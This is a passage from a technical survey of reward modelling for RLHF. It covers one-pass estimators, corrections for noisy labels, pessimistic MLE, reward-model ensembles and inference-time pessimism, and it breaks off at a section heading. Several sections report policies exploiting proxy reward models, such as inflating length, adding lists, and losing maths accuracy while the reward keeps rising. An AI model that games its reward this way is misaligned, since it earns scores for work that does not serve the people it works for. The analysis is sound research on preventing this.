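The estimator of Li and colleagues, which they published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, uses each comparison once and then discards it. The reward is linear in fixed features, $r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$. Let $z_t$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The negative log-likelihood of this one comparison has the gradient and Hessian

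$$g_t(\theta) = \big(\sigma(z_t^\top\theta) - y_t\big)\,z_t, \qquad H_t(\theta) = \sigma'(z_t^\top\theta)\, z_t z_t^\top.$$

The gradient measures how wrong the prediction was, and the Hessian measures how much the comparison reveals about $\theta$. The comparison reveals little when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, because the slope $\sigma'$ is then close to zero.

For each new comparison, the algorithm does the following:

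1. It replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current estimate $\theta_t$.
2. It summarises all earlier comparisons in one matrix, $\mathcal{H}_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} H_i(\theta_{i+1})$, which adds up their curvature.
3. It moves to the new estimate
$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\left\{ g_t(\theta_t)^\top\theta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2_{\widetilde{\mathcal{H}}_t}\right\}, \qquad \widetilde{\mathcal{H}}_t = \mathcal{H}_t + \eta H_t(\theta_t),$$
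where $\|v\|_A^2 = v^\top A v$, $\eta$ is a step size and $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameters.

This update is a form of online mirror descent, which is gradient descent with a chosen measure of distance, here a "local norm" built from the curvature. Ignoring the limits on $\theta$, the step is $-\eta\,\widetilde{\mathcal{H}}_t^{-1} g_t$, so the estimate moves little in directions that earlier comparisons have determined and further in the others. An earlier method for a related problem kept the exact loss, so it had to run an inner optimisation for every comparison. The quadratic approximation has a closed-form solution, so each update takes the same amount of computation however many comparisons came before.

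The theorem bounds the error of the estimate. Earlier proofs for maximum likelihood measured the error with $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} z_i z_i^\top$, which counts every comparison equally, and got a bound of order $\kappa\sqrt d$. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic function. Li and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt d$ in the local norm. Each comparison adds at least $1/\kappa$ as much to $\mathcal{H}_t$ as to $V_t$, so this converts to

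$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \sqrt\kappa\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{\mathcal{H}_t} \lesssim \sqrt{\kappa d},$$

an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. At the $\kappa$ of about 172 that they measured in training, the bound shrinks by a factor of 13.

That comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't mean the new estimator is 13 times as accurate. According to textbook statistics, maximum likelihood with plenty of data and a correct model also has an error of about $\sqrt d$ in the local norm, and no well-behaved estimator does better. The factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ therefore probably comes from loose bounds in the older proofs. If so, the new estimator should be about as accurate as maximum likelihood, and its only advantage should be that it needs less computation.

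The code also departs from the theorem. Li and colleagues judged the full matrix too expensive for large models, so the code uses the curvature of the current loss alone and replaces the accumulated history with a damping term $\lambda_t I$ that grows during training. It then solves for the step approximately, with three iterations of the conjugate gradient method. If each update used a single comparison, the step would be

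$$\big(\lambda_t I + \sigma' z_t z_t^\top\big)^{-1} g_t = \frac{g_t}{\lambda_t + \sigma'\|z_t\|^2},$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with an adjusted step length. A batch of several comparisons lets the method reweight their gradients against each other, but the matrix that carries the guarantee is gone. For a last layer with 4,096 features, that matrix would take only 67 megabytes, so a test of the exact update looks feasible.

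### Accuracy and speed on Llama and Qwen

In the main test, each method could choose 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback to train a reward model. Li and colleagues tested both estimators with random and with active selection. In theory, the active rule picks the pair of responses whose feature difference is largest under $\mathcal{H}_t^{-1}$, but the code pairs the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons and training time for reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

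| Estimator and selection | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, active | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, active (full method) | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |

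With random selection, changing the estimator lowered accuracy by about half a point on both models, which is within the noise. The full method has the best score on Llama, but it is only 0.9 points ahead of maximum likelihood with random selection, and on Qwen it is 0.25 points behind that baseline. The lead on Llama also depends on active selection, which added 1.5 points to the one-pass estimator there and only 0.3 on Qwen. These results are not evidence that the new estimator learns more from a given set of labels.

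Training took less than a third as long as with the baseline on both models, but this is a smaller speedup than one might expect from the theory. With batches of eight, refitting from scratch after every batch would process 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass. Either both methods spend much of their time on work that is the same for both, such as running the language model to get the features, or the baseline did less computation than full refits require.

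The one-pass estimator looked better on passive data, where the algorithm does not choose its comparisons. Li and colleagues drew 30,000 comparisons at random and fitted the baseline by stochastic gradient descent. The new estimator reached a lower loss sooner and had higher held-out accuracy on both models with UltraFeedback, and on Llama with a mixture of several preference data sets. But plain gradient descent is a weak optimiser here. The gap narrowed when the researchers added the momentum terms of Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, to both methods. They suggest that Adam already supplies some second-order information. It scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which is a crude version of a local norm.

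This also matters for the speed claim, because developers usually train a reward model with a single pass of Adam or a similar optimizer, which also takes a constant amount of computation per comparison. An online loop can continue from the previous weights when new labels arrive. The one-pass method has no obvious speed advantage over such a loop, and its extra Hessian calculations probably make each step slower. It saves time for someone who would otherwise refit the model repeatedly.

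The training-stage tests never train a policy. They measure the reward model's held-out accuracy, which is a weak guide to how a policy will turn out. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that simulated deployment and updated a policy, Llama-3.2-1B. They split a set of prompts into 20 chunks. After each chunk, the policy wrote 64 responses, a selection rule picked pairs of them, and an 8B reward model simulated the labeller. Their rule pairs the response with the highest predicted reward with another from near the top, so that users see two good answers. With either estimator, this rule earned more cumulative reward than choosing random pairs, the best two responses, or the best and the worst. When the selection rule was the same, the two estimators performed about equally well. They also performed about equally well when training updated every layer of the reward model, as is normal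 practice, instead of only the last one.

DPO beat random selection with maximum likelihood in this simulation but did worse than the methods that used the new selection rule. This result doesn't isolate the estimator's effect, because the way of choosing responses also changed.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Maximum likelihood is more vulnerable when labels are wrong. If a labeller clicks the wrong button on a pair where one response is clearly better, that label can produce a very large loss. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) model such errors by assuming that each true label is randomly flipped with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half.

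Let $L$ be the DPO loss on a comparison as recorded and $L'$ the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO, or rDPO, minimises

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. If the clean label has loss $L_c$ and its reverse has loss $L_c'$, averaging the numerator over a possible flip gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_c - \varepsilon L_c'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_c' - \varepsilon L_c\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)L_c.$$

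The effect is easier to see in another form. Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours the recorded winner. For the logistic loss $L' = L + m$, so

$$\hat L = L - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

When 40% of labels are flipped, rDPO therefore adds a constant push of strength 2 towards whichever response the label favours, even if the label is wrong. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the extra push makes up for the confidence lost to the flips. Label smoothing, an older heuristic for noisy data, pushes the other way by adding $\varepsilon m$ to the loss, which makes the policy less confident.

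The correction has a price. The loss $\hat L$ has no lower limit, so a network able to memorise individual comparisons can keep reducing it by favouring the recorded winners ever more strongly. The theorem avoids this by bounding the parameters. For log-linear policies, and a starting policy that covers all the features, it gives a suboptimality gap of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

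The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. For neural-network policies, the paper's error bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They also applied the same correction to the loss of an ordinary reward model and trained a policy against that model with PPO. The table gives the average true reward of each final policy, the highest of which was 0.99.

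| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, uncorrected | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction recovered everything DPO lost and about three quarters of what PPO lost. The test favoured the correction, because the noise had exactly the form the theorem assumes and an unusually high rate. Uncorrected DPO scored 0.93 after 200 training steps and 0.72 after 400, so stopping early would have avoided part of the damage.

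A second test used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, and measured how much training raised the win rate against the data set's preferred responses. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement over the starting model was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with label smoothing. For GPT-2 Large, it was 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively. rDPO's leads are smaller here, but the text is more realistic. Real labelling errors are probably more common when two responses are close in quality, and a single flip rate cannot represent that variation.

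The experiments leave out an obvious competitor. If labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the correct likelihood gives the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues derive this loss but set it aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Under the same assumptions, however, it also leads to the right policy as data accumulate, so a biased loss value need not mean a biased policy. It also limits the damage from any single label, since it can't exceed $-\log\varepsilon$, or 2.3 at a flip rate of 10%. The label-smoothing baseline is only an upper bound on this loss. The results are good evidence for modelling the noise, but they don't show that this requires giving up maximum likelihood.

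### Two chances to be right

Modelling noise as flipped labels still assumes that the underlying preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) drops this assumption, using a method from causal inference. Its target is the probability that a response from the policy $\pi$ is preferred to one from the reference policy, which is meaningful even if no reward function explains people's choices.

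One way to estimate this probability is to fit a preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts how often $y$ beats $y'$, and apply it to the policy's responses. This fails if the preference model is wrong. Another is to reweight the recorded outcomes by how much more often the policy would write each response than the reference policy does. This fails if the estimate of the reference policy is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them. For a comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $Z=1$ if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, it averages

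$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\,(w_1-w_2)\big(Z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big), \qquad w_a=\frac{\pi(y_a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the policy's true chance of winning is 70%, but the preference model puts it at 60%. With correct weights, the second term adds 10 points on average, which brings the estimate to 70%. If the preference model is right, the prediction errors $Z-\hat g$ average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. When both are wrong, the estimate's average error is the product of the two errors. If all the weights are 20% too large, for example, the second term adds 12 points on average and the estimate comes to 72%, which is 2 points too high.

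The algorithm, DRPO, chooses the policy that maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. Xu, Ye and colleagues proved that the estimator converges to the true probability if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. If both are correct, they proved, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller mean squared error in large samples. By their analysis, the standard pipeline with PPO is robust to a wrong reference policy but not to a wrong preference or reward model, while DPO depends heavily on the reference policy.

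The weights can become very large for language models. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a few comparisons can dominate the estimate. The code therefore clips large weights, which keeps training stable but corrects less of the error when the preference model is wrong. The reference policy may also be unknown, as it is for UltraFeedback, in which case Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate it by supervised training on the dataset's responses. They report that DRPO performed better and more robustly than existing algorithms in their experiments. In theory, such a gain is most plausible when the data come from one known model and the policy stays close to it, because the weights are then accurate and moderate.

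### Classification in place of the likelihood

For some uses, a reward model needs to put responses in the right order but doesn't need accurate reward gaps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) focuses on this property, called order consistency. Bradley-Terry is one way to achieve it, and the paper proposes ordinary binary classifiers as another. Such a classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its output serves as the reward. The paper's experiments cover more than 12,000 setups, with six base language models and two data sets.

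A classifier that predicts how often a response wins is simpler, but unlike Bradley-Terry, it ignores the strength of the opponent. Suppose a response with a true reward of 2 always faces opponents with a reward of 3, while a response to the same prompt with a reward of 0 always faces opponents with a reward of −1. The better response wins 27% of the time and the worse one 73%, so the classifier will rank them the wrong way round. This problem goes away if all responses to a prompt face opponents from the same distribution, which random pairing ensures but active selection may not.

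How useful the order of the scores is on its own depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response after any transformation that preserves their order, but the KL-regularised policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Tuning $\beta$ can compensate if every gap is scaled by the same factor, but not if the gaps are scaled by different factors. A classifier that matches Bradley-Terry in ranking can therefore still lead PPO to a different policy.

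Other work generalises Bradley-Terry instead of dropping it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models preferences in a broader probabilistic framework and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case under particular distributional assumptions. A more flexible model can fit choices that the logistic curve cannot, but it has more to learn from the same labels.

Some failures of reward models may have little to do with the choice of estimator. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss are prone to over-optimisation and generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. They trace this mainly to the network's hidden states, the vectors from which the last layer computes the reward, varying too much in size. A theory with fixed features, like that of one-pass reward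 modelling, takes these vectors as given, so a better estimate of the last layer would not correct them.

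## Pessimistic reward models

Another change to the pipeline is pessimism, which keeps the maximum likelihood fit but lowers the estimated reward by an amount that grows with its uncertainty.

### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that maximum likelihood without pessimism can lead to a bad policy no matter how many comparisons there are. Its example has one prompt, four responses and a reward that is linear in three features, with true weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Labellers compare responses 1 and 2 a total of $n-1$ times, and responses 2 and 3 only once.

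Response 3's reward is 1 higher than response 2's, so it loses their single comparison about 27% of the time. The last column below shows the maximum likelihood estimates after such a loss when $n$ is large. The weights must sum to zero, and the weight vector can have a length of at most 2.

| Response | Features | Times in the data | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | $n-1$ | −0.9 | 1.46 |
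| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | $n$ | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One unlucky label moves the first weight from −1 to about 1.36, the highest value allowed. The policy then picks response 1, which is worse than the best response by 1.0. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the same value for the first feature and comparing them gives no information about its weight. The expected gap therefore settles at about 0.27.

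The estimate is still good by the usual measure. The standard error bound for maximum likelihood uses the norm $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$ and $z_i$ is the feature difference in comparison $i$. This norm gives little weight to errors in directions that rarely appear in the data. The first weight is off by 2.36, but only one of the $n$ comparisons involves it, so it contributes an error of $2.36/\sqrt n$, or 0.024 after 10,000 comparisons.

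### The confidence set and the penalty

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, pessimistic MLE, starts from the set of weights that the data have not ruled out:

$$\Theta_n=\Big\{\theta : \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f\Big\}, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $C$ is an unspecified one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true weights. The algorithm scores each policy by the worst weights in the set and picks the policy with the highest score:

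$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta_n}\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v) - f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The last term is known as an elliptical penalty, since the confidence set is an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions the data measure least. The fixed vector $v$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. If all responses share a feature, no comparison can determine its weight, and without $v$ every policy would pay a huge penalty for this harmless uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

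In the example, with $v=0$, the penalty on response 1 is about $f\sqrt n$. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, this penalty stays roughly constant as $n$ grows. The penalty on response 4 is about $f$, so it shrinks to zero. Response 4 isn't in the data, but it differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so a linear model can learn about it from comparisons of responses 1 and 2. The theorem bounds the suboptimality gap by a constant times $f\,\|\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$, which depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but not on how well they cover other policies. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor.

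The theorem's penalty is very conservative. If $C=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, then $f$ is about $46/\sqrt n$ in this example. Until $n$ passes 200,000, the penalised score of response 4 is below zero and the algorithm picks response 3. The resulting loss is only 0.1, much less than the loss from choosing response 1, but a penalty of this size would also block many real improvements.

Zhu and colleagues tested pessimistic MLE only on this four-response problem, with 10 to 500 simulated comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. The maximum likelihood estimate converged in the norm above, but its policy stayed bad, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrank. They also simulated rankings of several responses, but they did not train a language model or a neural reward model.

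### Why the penalty does not carry over to a network

Ordinary reward-model training changes the features, so a matrix $\Sigma$ accumulated during training would mix old features with new ones. Developers can compute $\Sigma$ afterwards from the final features, but the penalty then accounts only for errors in the last layer's weights. If training has placed a bad response close to good ones in feature space, the reward will be wrong and the penalty will be small.

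Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the new bound has a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more data. They list slowly changing features as an open problem. They also suggest that the standard pipeline's regularisation is already a form of pessimism. A new penalty therefore has to improve on a well-chosen KL penalty to be useful.

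### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage an ordinary reward model does. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

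$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ is not the KL coefficient here). Both curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy's own score keeps going up. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

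*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, the quantity that most sample-complexity theorems are about.

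Gao and colleagues found that, in their runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Policies at the same KL distance had about the same gold score whatever the penalty, so the penalty could prevent the decline in gold score but not raise its peak. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a method that uses information about uncertainty could do better than the KL penalty.

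### Ensembles

The most common substitute for the elliptical penalty is disagreement among several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The setup followed Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$N$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance rules prevented over-optimisation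 in this setting, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty eliminated it.

These results favour pessimism, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. The ensemble has five times as many parameters as the single model, and the improvements are measured at the end of optimisation, when the policy has had the most time to exploit the single model's errors.

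Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each into five reward models, to compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

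On summaries, best-of-$N$ with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of reward models fine-tuned with different seeds reached 87.3%, and an ensemble pretrained with different seeds reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may inflate all three win rates, but ensembles also did better under a separate language-model judge.

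The 90% figure came from simply averaging the reward models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between most ways of combining scores. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller reward models on summaries. Most of the gain in this study therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, rather than from the pessimism the theorem relies on.

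Ensembles also need a lot of compute, since PPO has to score every response with every member. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces the separate models with three linear heads on one shared network. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this reduced over-optimisation compared with standard PPO.

### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose member $i$ gives a response the score

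$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is an error common to all members and $e_i$ is its own. The variance across members depends only on the $e_i$, so the penalty is zero if all the error is in $b$. Averaging doesn't remove $b$ either. If both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, a single model's total error has a standard deviation of 1.41. With five members this falls to 1.10, and with infinitely many it is still 1.

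*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for trained policies. If the errors of the ensemble's $n$ members average to zero, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble did not prevent unwanted changes in responses when its members mistakenly rewarded the same changes. After RLHF on dialogue data, about half the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and they became shorter and lost numerical details when it rewarded factual accuracy.

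*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several language models as evaluators. Combining their judgements made training smoother, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

One option is to make the ensemble members more diverse. The results with different pretraining seeds support this, but few developers can pretrain a model five times, and even those ensembles missed the errors above. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that judges with related data and architectures can still share errors, so adding more of them may achieve little. Another option is to penalise responses that are far from the training data, which is possible even when all the reward models agree.

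### Penalties from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, built such a penalty from one trained reward model. Let $e(x,y)$ be the vector from which the last layer computes the reward. Their uncertainty estimate is

$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)}, \qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\sum_{y\in\{y_{w,i},\,y_{l,i}\}}e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top,$$

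with $b$ setting its size. A response unlike those in the training data gets a high value, and the calculation is cheap once $M^{-1}$ is known. The guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network, in which features barely move during training. The assumption thus restores the fixed features that real reward models lack.

The algorithm, AdvPO, keeps the usual KL penalty and optimises the policy against the reward model's worst last-layer weights in an ellipsoid around their estimate. It also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good answers from the data set. Solving for the worst weights gives Zhu and colleagues' penalised objective, with the average features of the reference responses as $v$. The penalty applies to the policy's average features, so uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel, which makes it less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response.

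In their theory, Zhu and colleagues build the matrix from feature differences between paired responses, but $M$ uses the features of each response separately. This may matter because if every response in the data has the same value of some feature, its weight can't be estimated from comparisons, yet that direction counts as well measured under $M$. A new response without the feature can then look safer than it is.

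In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, $U$ rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the divergence less well, especially on summaries. Zhang and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preference data and used both GPT-4 and human labelling to judge the responses. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

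| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| Separate penalty on each response, using $U$ | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Penalty from three-model ensemble | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO's large win over PPO on summaries overstates the effect of pessimism, because its lead fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO also had the reference responses. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 test prompts for summaries, in which case a 16-point lead has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The dialogue results also favour AdvPO, so the penalty probably helps.

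*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty, also derived from pessimism, on the distance between a response's features and those of the supervised model's responses. Penalties like these can catch some errors that ensembles miss, but they don't remove bias. If labellers slightly but consistently prefer longer summaries, a linear reward model will learn a positive weight for length with little uncertainty. The estimated gain and the penalty then both grow in proportion to the extra length, and the gain stays larger.

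### Comparison with a tuned KL penalty

Both ensemble studies varied the KL penalty. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation of a single reward model, and this reduced performance considerably. With the worst-case or variance rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and hardly reduced performance. At every coefficient they tried, the two rules matched or beat the single model's final score, and their advantage was clearest when the penalty was small.

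Eisenstein and colleagues ran a better test by training a separate policy roughly to convergence at each of several KL penalties. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds gave a better trade-off between reward and KL distance than single reward models, so tuning the single model's penalty would not have matched them. This is good evidence for diverse ensembles but weaker evidence for pessimism, because simple averaging did well in the same study.

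Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical reason why the advantage should depend on the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a KL cost for doing so, with the same coefficient $\beta$ as the policy's penalty. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\;\approx\;\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

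where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the uncertain reward. The approximation is exact if the uncertainty is Gaussian. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, so pessimism makes little difference under a strong KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the minimum.

The variance rule can be very inaccurate between these extremes. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the variance rule gives −2.6, far below the lowest score. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. They derive these rules but do not test them on a language model.

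*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more broadly that correcting the reward is more direct than using a KL penalty, which only limits how far the policy can move towards a wrong reward. This is true in principle, but the correction has to target the actual errors, and the shared errors described above show how hard that is.

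### Pessimism at inference time

Pessimism can also be applied without training a policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose among sampled responses with an imperfect reward model. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from the reference policy. It proves that any selection method, however much computation it uses, can in the worst case earn at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$ less reward than a good policy with coverage coefficient $C^*$.

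Best-of-$N$ can do much worse than necessary, because a larger $N$ makes it more likely to sample a rare response that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose a bad response has a probability of 0.1%, a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 10, while all other responses have true and estimated rewards of 5. The mean squared error is only 0.1, but best-of-$N$ selects the bad response about 1% of the time with $N=10$ and almost always with $N=10{,}000$.

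Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples instead from an approximation to

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the best policy under a $\chi^2$ penalty, which punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. A response's probability therefore grows linearly with its estimated reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the KL-regularised policy gives the bad response 96% of the time and the $\chi^2$ policy 1.1% of the time. The algorithm draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and uses rejection sampling, which accepts or discards each one at random according to its weight. Huang and colleagues proved that its guarantee is optimal up to constants and does not get worse as $N$ grows.

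In experiments on GSM8K with an openly available reward model and several language models, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose at first and then fell as $N$ increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not decline. This is one of the closer matches between theory and experiment in this literature, partly because the algorithm takes the reward model as given and needs no assumption about its features. In practice, the method mostly protects against choosing too large an $N$. Best-of-$N$ with a well-tuned $N$ is also optimal under a stricter coverage condition, and the pessimistic method has its own parameter, $\beta$, to set.

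## Pessimism built into direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores a penalty could lower. Making it pessimistic requires changing its loss, or training several policies and combining them cautiously.

### Why DPO needs all-policy coverage

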